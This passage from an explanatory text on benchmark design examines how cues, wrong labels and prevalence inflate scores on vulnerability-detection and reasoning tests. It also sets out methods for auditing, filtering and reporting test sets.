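Ding and colleagues are probably right to see the drop as evidence that BigVul scores overstate what such models can do, but the 65-point drop has several causes. About 15 points come from training on one dataset and testing on another, since the same model scored 18.05% after training on PrimeVul.

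Prevalence explains part of the rest. If 5.6% of BigVul's test functions are labelled vulnerable, as in the split that *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses, StarCoder2's accuracy and F1 imply a recall of 73% and a false positive rate of 2.4%. With the same two rates on PrimeVul's test split, the model's F1 would be about 56%. The lower prevalence would therefore lower F1 by about 12 points even if the model were equally good at the task on both datasets.

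Exact duplicates account for less. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions also appear in the training data. If the model got all of these right, leaving them out would lower its recall to about 69% and its F1 by roughly another two points. Near-copies may matter more, because BigVul's random split can put functions from the same commit in both the training and test data. PrimeVul instead puts the newest commits in the test set.

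That leaves roughly 35 points to be explained by wrong labels, cues and harder items, and nobody has separated their effects. Wrong labels are common in BigVul. An earlier hand check, which Ding and colleagues cite, found that only 25% of its "vulnerable" labels were correct, and Risse, Liu and Böhme found 39%. Nearly half of the errors they found were in functions that developers had changed only to keep them consistent with a fix elsewhere. Random label errors would lower a model's score, but systematic ones may raise it if the model learns which functions tend to change alongside a fix.

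Wrong labels also limit the pair score that even a perfect detector can reach. If neither version of a function is vulnerable, a perfect detector calls both benign and fails the pair. By Ding and colleagues' count, only 36% of the functions labeled vulnerable in Risse and Böhme's paired dataset actually are, so a perfect detector would have a pair score of about 36%. On PrimeVul, its score would be about 90%. These counts depend heavily on who does the checking. In three hand checks of the dataset from which Risse and Böhme took their vulnerable functions, the share of correct labels was 24%, 47% and 68%.

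### Counting variables instead of finding flaws

Cleaner labels do not remove the cues. Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, trained a classifier on 23 simple measures of each function, such as the number of loops and return statements. Its F1 on PrimeVul was 20.32%, compared with 20.69% for UniXcoder, the best language model they tested. The difference is well within the uncertainty. Random guessing scored 4.42%. A classifier given only the number of local variables achieved more than 90% of the F1 of the classifier using all 23 measures.

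Functions with many variables tend to be long, and length is a strong cue for vulnerability in these data. Bian and colleagues divided PrimeVul's training functions into five groups by length and found that 0.27% of the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest. The correlation is real, since a long function has more room for a flaw. But length is not what makes a function vulnerable, and a detector that relies on it can't identify what needs fixing.

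Two systems can have the same F1 and make their decisions differently. Weissberg and colleagues therefore took earlier and later versions of each function and compared the changes in the 23 measures with the changes in the models' predictions. The measures explained 42% of the variation for UniXcoder and 25% for LineVul, both small models, but almost none for two models with about 7 billion parameters. Because the larger models detected vulnerabilities no better, Weissberg and colleagues suspect that they use other simple features, but the evidence doesn't establish this. The results also don't prove that changes in the measures caused the small models' predictions to change, because real edits change much more than the 23 measures.

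### Newer models on paired code

Ding and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on PrimeVul's pairs, once with two worked examples in the prompt and once with instructions to reason step by step. In 2026, Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs from several sources, including 423 from PrimeVul. The table shows the share of pairs with each outcome.

| Model | Both right | Both "vulnerable" | Both "benign" | Reversed | Net score (points) |
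|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, worked examples | 5.1% | 71.6% | 21.5% | 1.8% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 12.9% | 54.3% | 24.5% | 8.3% | 4.6 |
| Random guesser, same pairs | 22.7% | 26.2% | 26.4% | 24.7% | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 |

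Ding and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 could not beat random guessing. This is true of its pair score, but the comparison understates GPT-4's ability. Guessing on each version independently produces many correct pairs and just as many reversed ones, whereas GPT-4 usually gave both versions the same answer. With step-by-step reasoning, it got 73 pairs right and reversed 47. The 95% interval for its net score is about 1 to 8 points, so it had a very slight ability to tell the versions apart.

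The same problem affects newer models. Flipping a coin gives an expected pair score of 25%, which is higher than the scores of 65 of the 68 models Cichoń and Dmitruk tested. They therefore prefer the net score, and 37 of the models can't be distinguished from guessing on that measure. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has a higher pair score than Claude Opus 4.8 but a much lower net score, because it reversed far more pairs.

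F1 did not reflect these differences well. GPT-5.2 had the highest F1 of the seven models in the main comparison, at 0.672, but a model that always answered "vulnerable" would score almost exactly the same. Across six sets of pairs, F1 correlated at 0.86 with how often a model called both versions vulnerable, but at only 0.16 with its pair score.

A model may give a correct verdict but a wrong explanation. *Beyond True or False* (2026) checked the reasons that ten models gave and found that 30.3% of their correct verdicts came with incorrect reasoning. In fewer than 30% of responses, the models reasoned correctly about both versions of the same code.

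Shu, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a better result in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Multilingual Vulnerability Detection at Dual Granularities*. They trained GPT-4o on functions from before and after fixes in seven programming languages, and it labelled 72% of a nearly balanced test set correctly, well above chance. But each function was scored separately rather than as part of a pair, and the data was split randomly within each language, so the other version of a test function may have been in the training data.

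AI agents now find many real vulnerabilities despite these low scores, partly because they can read the rest of a program and run it, while the paired tests show a model only one function. Risse, Liu and Böhme confirmed 151 vulnerable functions by hand and found that none could be identified as vulnerable without outside context. One of them crashes if another part of the program passes it a zero, and the function alone doesn't show whether that can happen. Cichoń and Dmitruk cite a multi-agent system that first works out what the code is supposed to do and gets 64% of PrimeVul's pairs right. No study has measured how well people do on the same pairs, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

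### Nested sentences with familiar and strange content

Testers can also change an item's content while keeping its structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) does this with nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail" has the same grammar but implausible content. The grammar alone determines who seated the waiter, so a model that follows the grammar should do equally well on both kinds of sentence.

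The dataset has 360 sentences with up to six nested clauses, and 9,720 questions about them. The models wrote short answers instead of choosing labels. When they answered without reasoning, accuracy was similar for plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With six, the average gap in accuracy was more than nine points.

Reasoning helped a great deal, but it did not consistently narrow the gap. These are the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on sentences with six nested clauses:

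| Questions | Plausible, no reasoning | Implausible, no reasoning | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (who did what) | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |
| Medium (counting, linking two clauses) | 55.7% | 57.4% | 84.1% | 71.0% |
| Hard (causes and consequences) | 18.0% | 15.6% | 58.8% | 60.8% |

When Claude reasoned, the gap on easy questions shrank from 38 points to 3, which suggests that it had been relying on what usually happens in the world and now did so much less. On medium questions, however, reasoning widened the gap from almost zero to 13 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the DeepSeek models gained more from reasoning on plausible sentences than on implausible ones. In one case, Gemini wrote that nobody in the sentence had read the mailman his rights, although the grammar showed that the teacher had.

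Models don't always do better on plausible sentences. On questions about the consequences of someone's involvement, models without reasoning got 20.4% right for implausible sentences and 14.8% for plausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues also report a median gap of 26.8 points between the two types for Claude without reasoning. This is probably a median of absolute gaps, because the published averages imply a mean advantage of only about 8 points for plausible sentences.

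Some of the gap may have causes other than shortcuts. The implausible sentences use different nouns and verbs, including rare ones such as "echolocated", so they may be harder to read. A comparison with 24 people found no consistent effect of plausibility, but three people per sentence were too few to detect a modest effect. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier.

### Cues that the edits leave behind

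The pair score guards only against shortcuts that rely on features both items share. The edit between them can also be a cue. If all the pairs in a test came from changing "every" to "some", a rule that checked only for "every" would get a perfect pair score.

Length is the most obvious such cue in vulnerability data. A fix often adds a check, and Bian and colleagues found that the fixed version was longer in 81.1% of PrimeVul's training pairs. They studied four small detectors trained on ordinary data, where longer functions are more likely to be vulnerable. All four rated the fixed version as more likely to be vulnerable in most test pairs.

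To show that length was responsible, Bian and colleagues took 133 pairs in which the fix had made the function longer. They added harmless comments to the vulnerable version until it was longer than the fixed one by the same amount. The table shows how often each detector rated the vulnerable version higher.

| Detector | Original pairs | Vulnerable version padded |
|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 12% | 91% |
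| UniXcoder | 28% | 59% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 22% | 70% |
| CodeT5 | 19% | 89% |

The comments changed nothing about how the code runs, yet they reversed most of the ratings.

The length cue misleads these detectors on paired data, but a model trained on pairs could learn the opposite rule, that the shorter version is the vulnerable one. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's data, this rule would be right for 87.5% of pairs if the model could compare the two versions directly. It helps much less when the model sees one function at a time, because a fixed length cut-off separates a pair only if it falls between the two lengths. The cue is therefore less useful on tests that require a separate verdict on each function than on tests that require choosing the worse version.

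Matching the lengths doesn't remove every trace of the edit. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 67 models. On pairs of nearly equal length, the typical classifier rated the vulnerable version higher 78% of the time. When the fix had removed code instead of adding it, this fell to 55%. The classifiers had apparently learned to recognise the kind of security-related code that fixes add, rather than the flaws themselves.

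### When a drop has another cause

A rewording can keep the correct answer and still make an item harder. "Is it false that Ana doesn't speak Portuguese?" has the same answer as "Does Ana speak Portuguese?", but it also tests whether a model can handle a double negative. Lower accuracy on the reworded item would therefore be weak evidence that the model had relied on the original wording. Even the balanced SimpleLogic items, which followed the same rules as the originals, seem to have been slightly harder.

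Unfamiliar wording can have the same effect, as may have happened with the renamed variables in Corr2Cause. Risse and Böhme checked for this by measuring how predictable their edited code was to a language model, and found that the edits had not made it less natural. Bian and colleagues padded both versions of each function with the same odd comments, which kept the difference in length. The detectors still preferred the wrong version, so the comments alone didn't explain the reversal.

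The edit may also fall outside the model's input. CodeBERT processes only the first 510 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a function. Among PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions with more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie entirely beyond that point. CodeBERT then receives the same input for the vulnerable and fixed versions, so it gives both the same label and scores 0 on the pair regardless of its reasoning ability.

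## Auditing and repairing a test set before release

Rewordings and minimal pairs show what a particular model relies on. A designer can also look for cues in the test set itself, before anyone reports a score on it. Many designers report no such check. When Balepur and colleagues surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets, 23% reported no quality control at all. A full audit has six steps:

1. Count the labels, overall and within each type of question.
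2. Run partial-input tests with existing models.
3. Train a model on part of the test set, with necessary information removed, and score it on the rest.
4. Rewrite or remove items whose answers are too easy to predict this way.
5. Repeat the first three steps on the repaired set, because repairs can create new cues.
6. Publish the no-reasoning baselines with the test.

### Counting labels and single cues

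Counting labels within each question type can reveal a baseline that the overall count does not show. Suppose half the questions are about causes and half are about effects, and "yes" is the right answer to 80% of the cause questions and 20% of the effect questions. The labels are balanced overall, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%, but answering "yes" to every cause question and "no" to every effect question scores 80%.

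*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports strong cues of this kind in two benchmarks that generate questions from templates. In VSI-Bench, which asks about rooms shown in videos, more than half of the counting questions have the answer "2". CV-Bench, which asks about images, includes questions about which object is closer. Books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of the 42 that mention one.

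A designer who checks thousands of words will find some that go with one label by luck. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, propose a standard significance test for this. If a feature appears in n items, a share p̂ of which have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected without any bias, then

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀) / n]

For the books, p̂ is 0.94 and p₀ is 0.5, so z = 7. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI and corrected for the number of tests, which puts the threshold at about z = 5. SNLI has three labels, so a word that appears 100 times must occur with one label about 57% of the time to count as a cue, while 36% is enough for a word that appears 10,000 times. The test flagged ordinary words such as "for" and "to", which occur with the neutral label slightly more often than chance.

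A high z-score indicates that a bias is real but doesn't measure how large it is. A word that goes with one label 36% of the time instead of 33% is almost useless by itself for predicting the label, though many such words together can be useful.

Collecting more items from the same writers doesn't correct a word's skew toward one label. Suppose a word should be equally common in positive and negative items, but writers discard a share r of the negative items that contain it. For every positive item with the word there are then 1 − r negative ones, so the share of items with the word that are positive is 1 / (2 − r). If r is 0.2, that share is about 0.56 however many items the writers produce.

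### Partial-input tests need a baseline too

A partial-input test measures how much the combined cues in one part of an item help a model answer correctly. On a visual benchmark, the tester removes the image and keeps the question. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) did this with four leading models from 2025 on six benchmarks. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy.

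This ratio exaggerates the problem somewhat because it doesn't subtract guessing. On a four-option test, a model that scores 50% with the images would keep half of that accuracy without them by guessing at random. The prompt also matters. GPT-5.1 scored markedly lower when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the researchers left the image out without saying so. A designer who tests only by asking for a guess may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

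*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova et al., 2026) shows how to allow for chance. The researchers ran three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions meant to require the image. On 20.2% of the questions, the models' average accuracy was the same with and without the image. The researchers then shuffled the no-image results across questions 999 times, which keeps each model's overall accuracy but breaks the link to particular questions. Accuracy still matched on an average of 17.0% of questions in the shuffled data, so the original result was only 3.2 percentage points above the rate expected by chance.

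The models cannot answer most of even the matching questions from the text. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303, and all three were right without the image on only 26. The excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where background knowledge could plausibly replace the image. One of the models, GPT-5-nano, gave no readable answer to 67.5% of the questions without images, so the result also depends on how often a model guesses.

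Repeating the test can help separate luck from a stable cue. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a visual reasoning benchmark, reports giving GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of its 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 on all three attempts. If every pass had come from an independent coin flip between two answers, the model would have passed about one in seven of those 67 tasks, or roughly 10, all three times. The results therefore give no sign that the model can reliably solve a large group of tasks without the images or videos.

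When many models are used to find questions that can be answered without the image, lucky guesses can make a question look solvable. *DatBench* (2026) queried 27 models without images and found that over 70% of the examples in its "General" category could be answered. If 27 models guessed independently on four-option questions, at least one would be right on nearly every question. A designer who removes such questions should therefore state how many models must answer correctly before a question counts as solvable without the image.

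### Training a probe on the test set

An untrained model may miss patterns that a model could learn from similar data. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training a text-only model on the test set itself, a procedure they call the Test-set Stress-Test:

1. Split the questions at random into k groups, or folds. Brown and colleagues use five.
2. Train a language model on four of the folds, using the questions, options and correct answers but no images.
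3. Score it on the remaining fold. For a multiple-choice question, the score is the probability it gives to the correct option. For a numerical question, it is a measure of how close the answer is.
4. Repeat until each fold has been the one left out. Every question then has a bias score from a model that did not train on it.
5. Average the bias scores and subtract the same model's average score before training. The difference is the gain from patterns in the test set.

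With Qwen2-7B as the probe, this takes about 36 minutes on one processor for the 5,130 questions of VSI-Bench. These are the results for five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training | Gain (points) | GPT-4o accuracy without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | 34.0% (multiple choice only) |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8% |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | not reported |
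| VideoMME (questions about videos) | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6% |
| MMMU (university-level questions) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3% |

The probe gained 17.9 points on VSI-Bench by learning regularities such as the common answer "2", but it gained nothing on MMMU. GPT-4o still correctly answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the image. Brown and colleagues conclude that success without images on MMMU comes mostly from a model's prior knowledge. Consistent with this, larger language models did better on MMMU without images, while model size made little difference on VSI-Bench.

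Before training, Qwen2-7B scored close to guessing on both VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions (25.5) and MMStar (24.2). Training added 13.6 points on the VSI-Bench questions but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the untrained scores alone would not reveal.

Learnable patterns and prior knowledge call for different repairs. A designer can remove a learnable pattern by changing the mix of questions and answers, but this does not remove a model's prior knowledge of, for example, how tall refrigerators usually are. The only remedy for that is to ask about things that vary more. Prior knowledge may also include the benchmark itself. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the dataset in the prompt significantly raised accuracy without images, which suggests that models had learned its patterns or some of its questions in training.

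The gain is a rough measure because it depends on how answers are scored. On MMMU it is −0.7 points when scored by the probability of the correct option, but +5.4 when scored by how often the model's top choice is right. On CV-Bench, the untrained model often began its answer with a word instead of an option letter, and Brown and colleagues gave those answers chance credit. Counting them as wrong would have raised the gain to 18.4 points, partly because training taught the model the answer format.

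Random folds can also put questions about the same room in both the training and test data. Keeping each room in a single fold lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, to 17.0 points. A small gain does not prove that a test is free of shortcuts, since a stronger probe might find more and a text-only probe cannot detect shortcuts in the images.

A simpler probe can identify the cue. Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on hand-chosen features. On questions about the size of an object, it scored 61.4%, compared with 29.9% for a baseline using common answers. It relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object. Dishwashers in the data average 90 cm and barely vary, while ceiling lights average 72 cm with a standard deviation of 56 cm. A designer could drop the dishwashers or include more dishwashers of unusual sizes.

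For a yes/no test of logic, a designer could give the probe only the conclusions, or only simple counts such as the number of rules. The features must not use the correct answer to the question being scored. To check this, the designer can shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and confirm that none of that fold's features change.

### Removing predictable items

Some repairs rewrite items or add new ones, but deleting items is easier to automate. AFLite, which *WinoGrande* (2019) introduced to filter a set of commonsense questions, works as follows:

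1. Train a language model on a small share of the items and discard those items. Use the model to turn each remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part and a held-out part, fit a simple classifier to the training part, and record its predictions for the held-out items. Repeat this many times.
3. Give each item a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct. An item that was held out 40 times and predicted correctly 36 times scores 0.9.
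4. Remove a batch of the items with the highest scores, provided the scores are above a set threshold.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when too few items pass the threshold or the dataset reaches its minimum size.

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied AFLite to SNLI in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, cutting the training set from 550,000 items to 92,000. A smaller training set alone could lower accuracy, so they also trained models on 92,000 randomly chosen items.

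| | Full SNLI | Random subset | After AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, premise and hypothesis | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's accuracy fell by only 4 points with the random subset, so most of its 30-point drop came from which items AFLite removed. But this doesn't show that shortcuts had inflated the original score by that much, because deleting items that models get right lowers accuracy even if the models got them right for good reasons. If a model is right on 900 of 1,000 items and a filter deletes 700 of the 900, its accuracy falls to 67%. AFLite's classifiers use the whole item, so they can't distinguish an item with a cue from one that is simply easy. The 10-point drop for people suggests that AFLite removed some of both, as Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge. The hypothesis-only score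 of 48.5% suggests that it also left some cues in.

Better evidence would be that models trained on the filtered data do better on other test sets. On HANS, the test for word-overlap shortcuts described earlier, RoBERTa's accuracy on one group of items was 28% after training on the full data and 46% after training on a filtered set of 182,000 items. Training on a random set of the same size gave 20%. However, Le Bras and colleagues scored only the HANS items where the hypothesis does not follow, so a model that simply predicted "entailment" less often would also have improved. On their other tests, the differences between training on the full and filtered data were mostly small.

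Brown and colleagues adapt the same loop in a method called Iterative Bias Pruning, which removes the questions with the highest bias scores in batches and recalculates the scores after each batch. Its probe is not given the image, so a high score means that the answer can be predicted without it, not just that the question is easy.

### What pruning did to VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues also released a pruned test, VSI-Bench-Debiased, which they made with hand-written filters for each question type rather than the automatic method. One filter uses how close an object's size is to the average for its kind. To measure the effect of pruning, they used LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model they had trained on 10,000 new questions made from VSI-Bench's templates. That training had raised its score on the original test by 20.4 points with video and 18.8 points without, so a model could improve almost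 as much without seeing the video.

| Test set | Questions | Score with video | Score without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 5,130 | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 2,362 | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Automatic pruning, same share removed | about 2,360 | not reported | not reported | 14.1 to 14.7 |
| Random removal, same share removed | about 2,360 | not reported | not reported | 12.2 to 12.4 |

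After filtering, the score without video fell by 12.7 points and the score with video fell by 8.4, which widened the gap between them. Removing questions at random left the gap almost unchanged, so the widening depends on which questions the filters removed. But of the seven models tested, only the two with the highest original scores without video showed a large change in the gap. For LLaVA-OneVision-7B, it narrowed by half a point.

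The filters removed 54% of the questions and changed the mix of question types. They removed 85.7% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The medium questions fell from 7.4% to 2.3% of the test, and the easy ones rose from 4.2% to 9.0%. A change in a model's average score may therefore partly reflect the new mix. Only 54 of the medium questions remain, too few for a precise score on that type. Brown and colleagues recommend using the pruned set alongside VSI-Bench rather than as a replacement. They did not rerun their probe on the pruned set, so nobody knows how much a model could learn from the patterns that remain.

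Different probes also flag different questions. The language model and the random forest together marked 1,132 VSI-Bench questions for removal, but only 68 were on both lists. The lists differed in length and ranking method, which explains some of the mismatch. Even with the same ranking method, replacing Qwen2-7B with Llama 3 8B changed about 40% of the top 1,000 questions. On MMMU, where the probe had learned little, using it to prune 100 questions had no more effect than removing 100 at random.

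### How far to balance a test

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. "Amazing" often appears in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also be negated or used sarcastically. A model that relies on the word has learned how reviewers write rather than how sentences get their meaning. On this view, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious, even one that holds in the real world.

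Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough. They give four training items: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can still memorise the four pairs. It may then label "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good".

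Balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn or test. The combination of all the words in an item is the item itself, so the designer would have to include every item twice with opposite labels. Balancing becomes impractical long before that point, as it did with the SimpleLogic data.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a useful middle ground. There is at least a partial one for items with two parts, such as premises and a conclusion. A designer can pair each conclusion with one set of premises that supports it and another that doesn't. No feature of the conclusion alone then predicts the label, but the premises and conclusion together still determine it. VQA v2, a set of questions about images, does this by giving each question a second image with a different answer. The method does not remove cues that involve both parts, such as the word overlap that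 HANS tests for.

They also argue that full balancing would be undesirable even if it were possible. People usually like receiving gifts, and a reader with no other information should assume so. A model could not learn this from data in which gifts please people exactly half the time. The objection is strong for training data and for tests of common sense, but weaker for a test of whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, because the designer of such a test wants to exclude these assumptions. Which correlations to remove therefore depends on what the test is supposed to measure.

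Editing items can reduce cues without discarding data, but it requires attention to how often the edits change the label. Gardner and colleagues show that, under strong independence assumptions, edited items are free of single-word cues if the edits change the label about half the time. Edits to questions from BoolQ, a yes/no reading test, typically changed the label 43% of the time, and most of the cues disappeared. Edits to film reviews always changed the label, and the edited set had about as many cues as the original.

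This advice applies only to edited items used on their own. If 60% of the original reviews containing a word are positive, and every edit reverses the label but keeps the word, then 40% of the edited reviews containing it are positive. Across the two sets together, the figure is 50%. Every edit should therefore reverse the label in a test that scores originals and edits as minimal pairs.

### Items that one model finds hard

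A filter that uses one model's predictions can make a test unfair to that model. Suppose two models each get 80% of the items right and make their errors independently. If a designer keeps only the items that the first model gets wrong, the first model scores 0% on the new test, while the second still scores 80%. Real models share many errors, and AFLite doesn't select items this directly, so the effect is smaller in practice.

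Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured how filtering affects model rankings by filtering four test sets with each of 18 models in turn. Apart from the weakest models, which had no room to fall, the model used for filtering typically dropped several places, and none rose. Rankings also became unstable. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model. The scores were then so close together and so little above chance that a few answers could change the order.

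Stronger filters also kept more of the items on which human annotators disagreed. Such items may be difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and accuracy does not distinguish between these cases. A filter that combines several models might be fairer, but Phang and colleagues expect that it would still select too many disputed items. People need to check those items before using them to rank models.

Filtering can also leave a test vulnerable to other models, as happened when Ovcharov filtered the Ukrainian exam for judges with Claude Haiku 4.5. HellaSwag's designers also used models to filter its wrong options, but cues remained. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model's results as evidence of how hard the new test is.

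### What to report beside a score

A published audit should list the checks that the designers have not completed. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning, does this in a short table. The table reports that a text-only model predicted the labels with an accuracy of 0.5, and it lists tests with shuffled or mismatched images for which the researchers had prepared inputs but had no model scores.

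Publishing the baselines lets readers notice problems with a paper's own results. Balepur and colleagues report an F1 of 0.68 for their best detector of test questions that appear online, and their table shows that flagging every question would give 0.70. The detector is still useful, since its accuracy is 71% compared with 54% for flagging everything, but its F1 alone would have been easy to misread.

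Suppose a designer writes 1,500 yes/no items like the one about Ana, removes 300 after an audit and tests a model on the other 1,200. The report could include:

- Label counts: "yes" is correct for 540 of the 1,200 items (45%), made up of 200 of the 500 items about "every" and "some", 240 of the 400 about "if", and 100 of the 300 about orderings such as "taller than".
- Constant predictors: always answering "no" has an accuracy of 55.0%, and always answering "yes" has an F1 of 0.62.
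- Question type: giving the most common answer for each type has an accuracy of 61.7%.
- Partial input: a probe that sees only the conclusion and the question type scores 54% untrained and 63% after training on the other folds. The trained probe scored 72% on the original 1,500 items.
- Repairs: the audit removed 100 of 600 items about "every" and "some", 50 of 450 about "if", and 150 of 450 about orderings. Removing 300 items at random left the probe at 72%.
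- Model score: recall is 85.0% for "yes" (95% interval 81.7% to 87.8%) and 90.0% for "no" (87.5% to 92.1%), for a balanced accuracy of 87.5% and an accuracy of 87.8%.
- Minimal pairs: on a separate set of 200 pairs, the model gets both items right in 150 and reverses both labels in 4.
- Missing checks: the designer has not yet tested reworded premises or a probe that sees only the premises.
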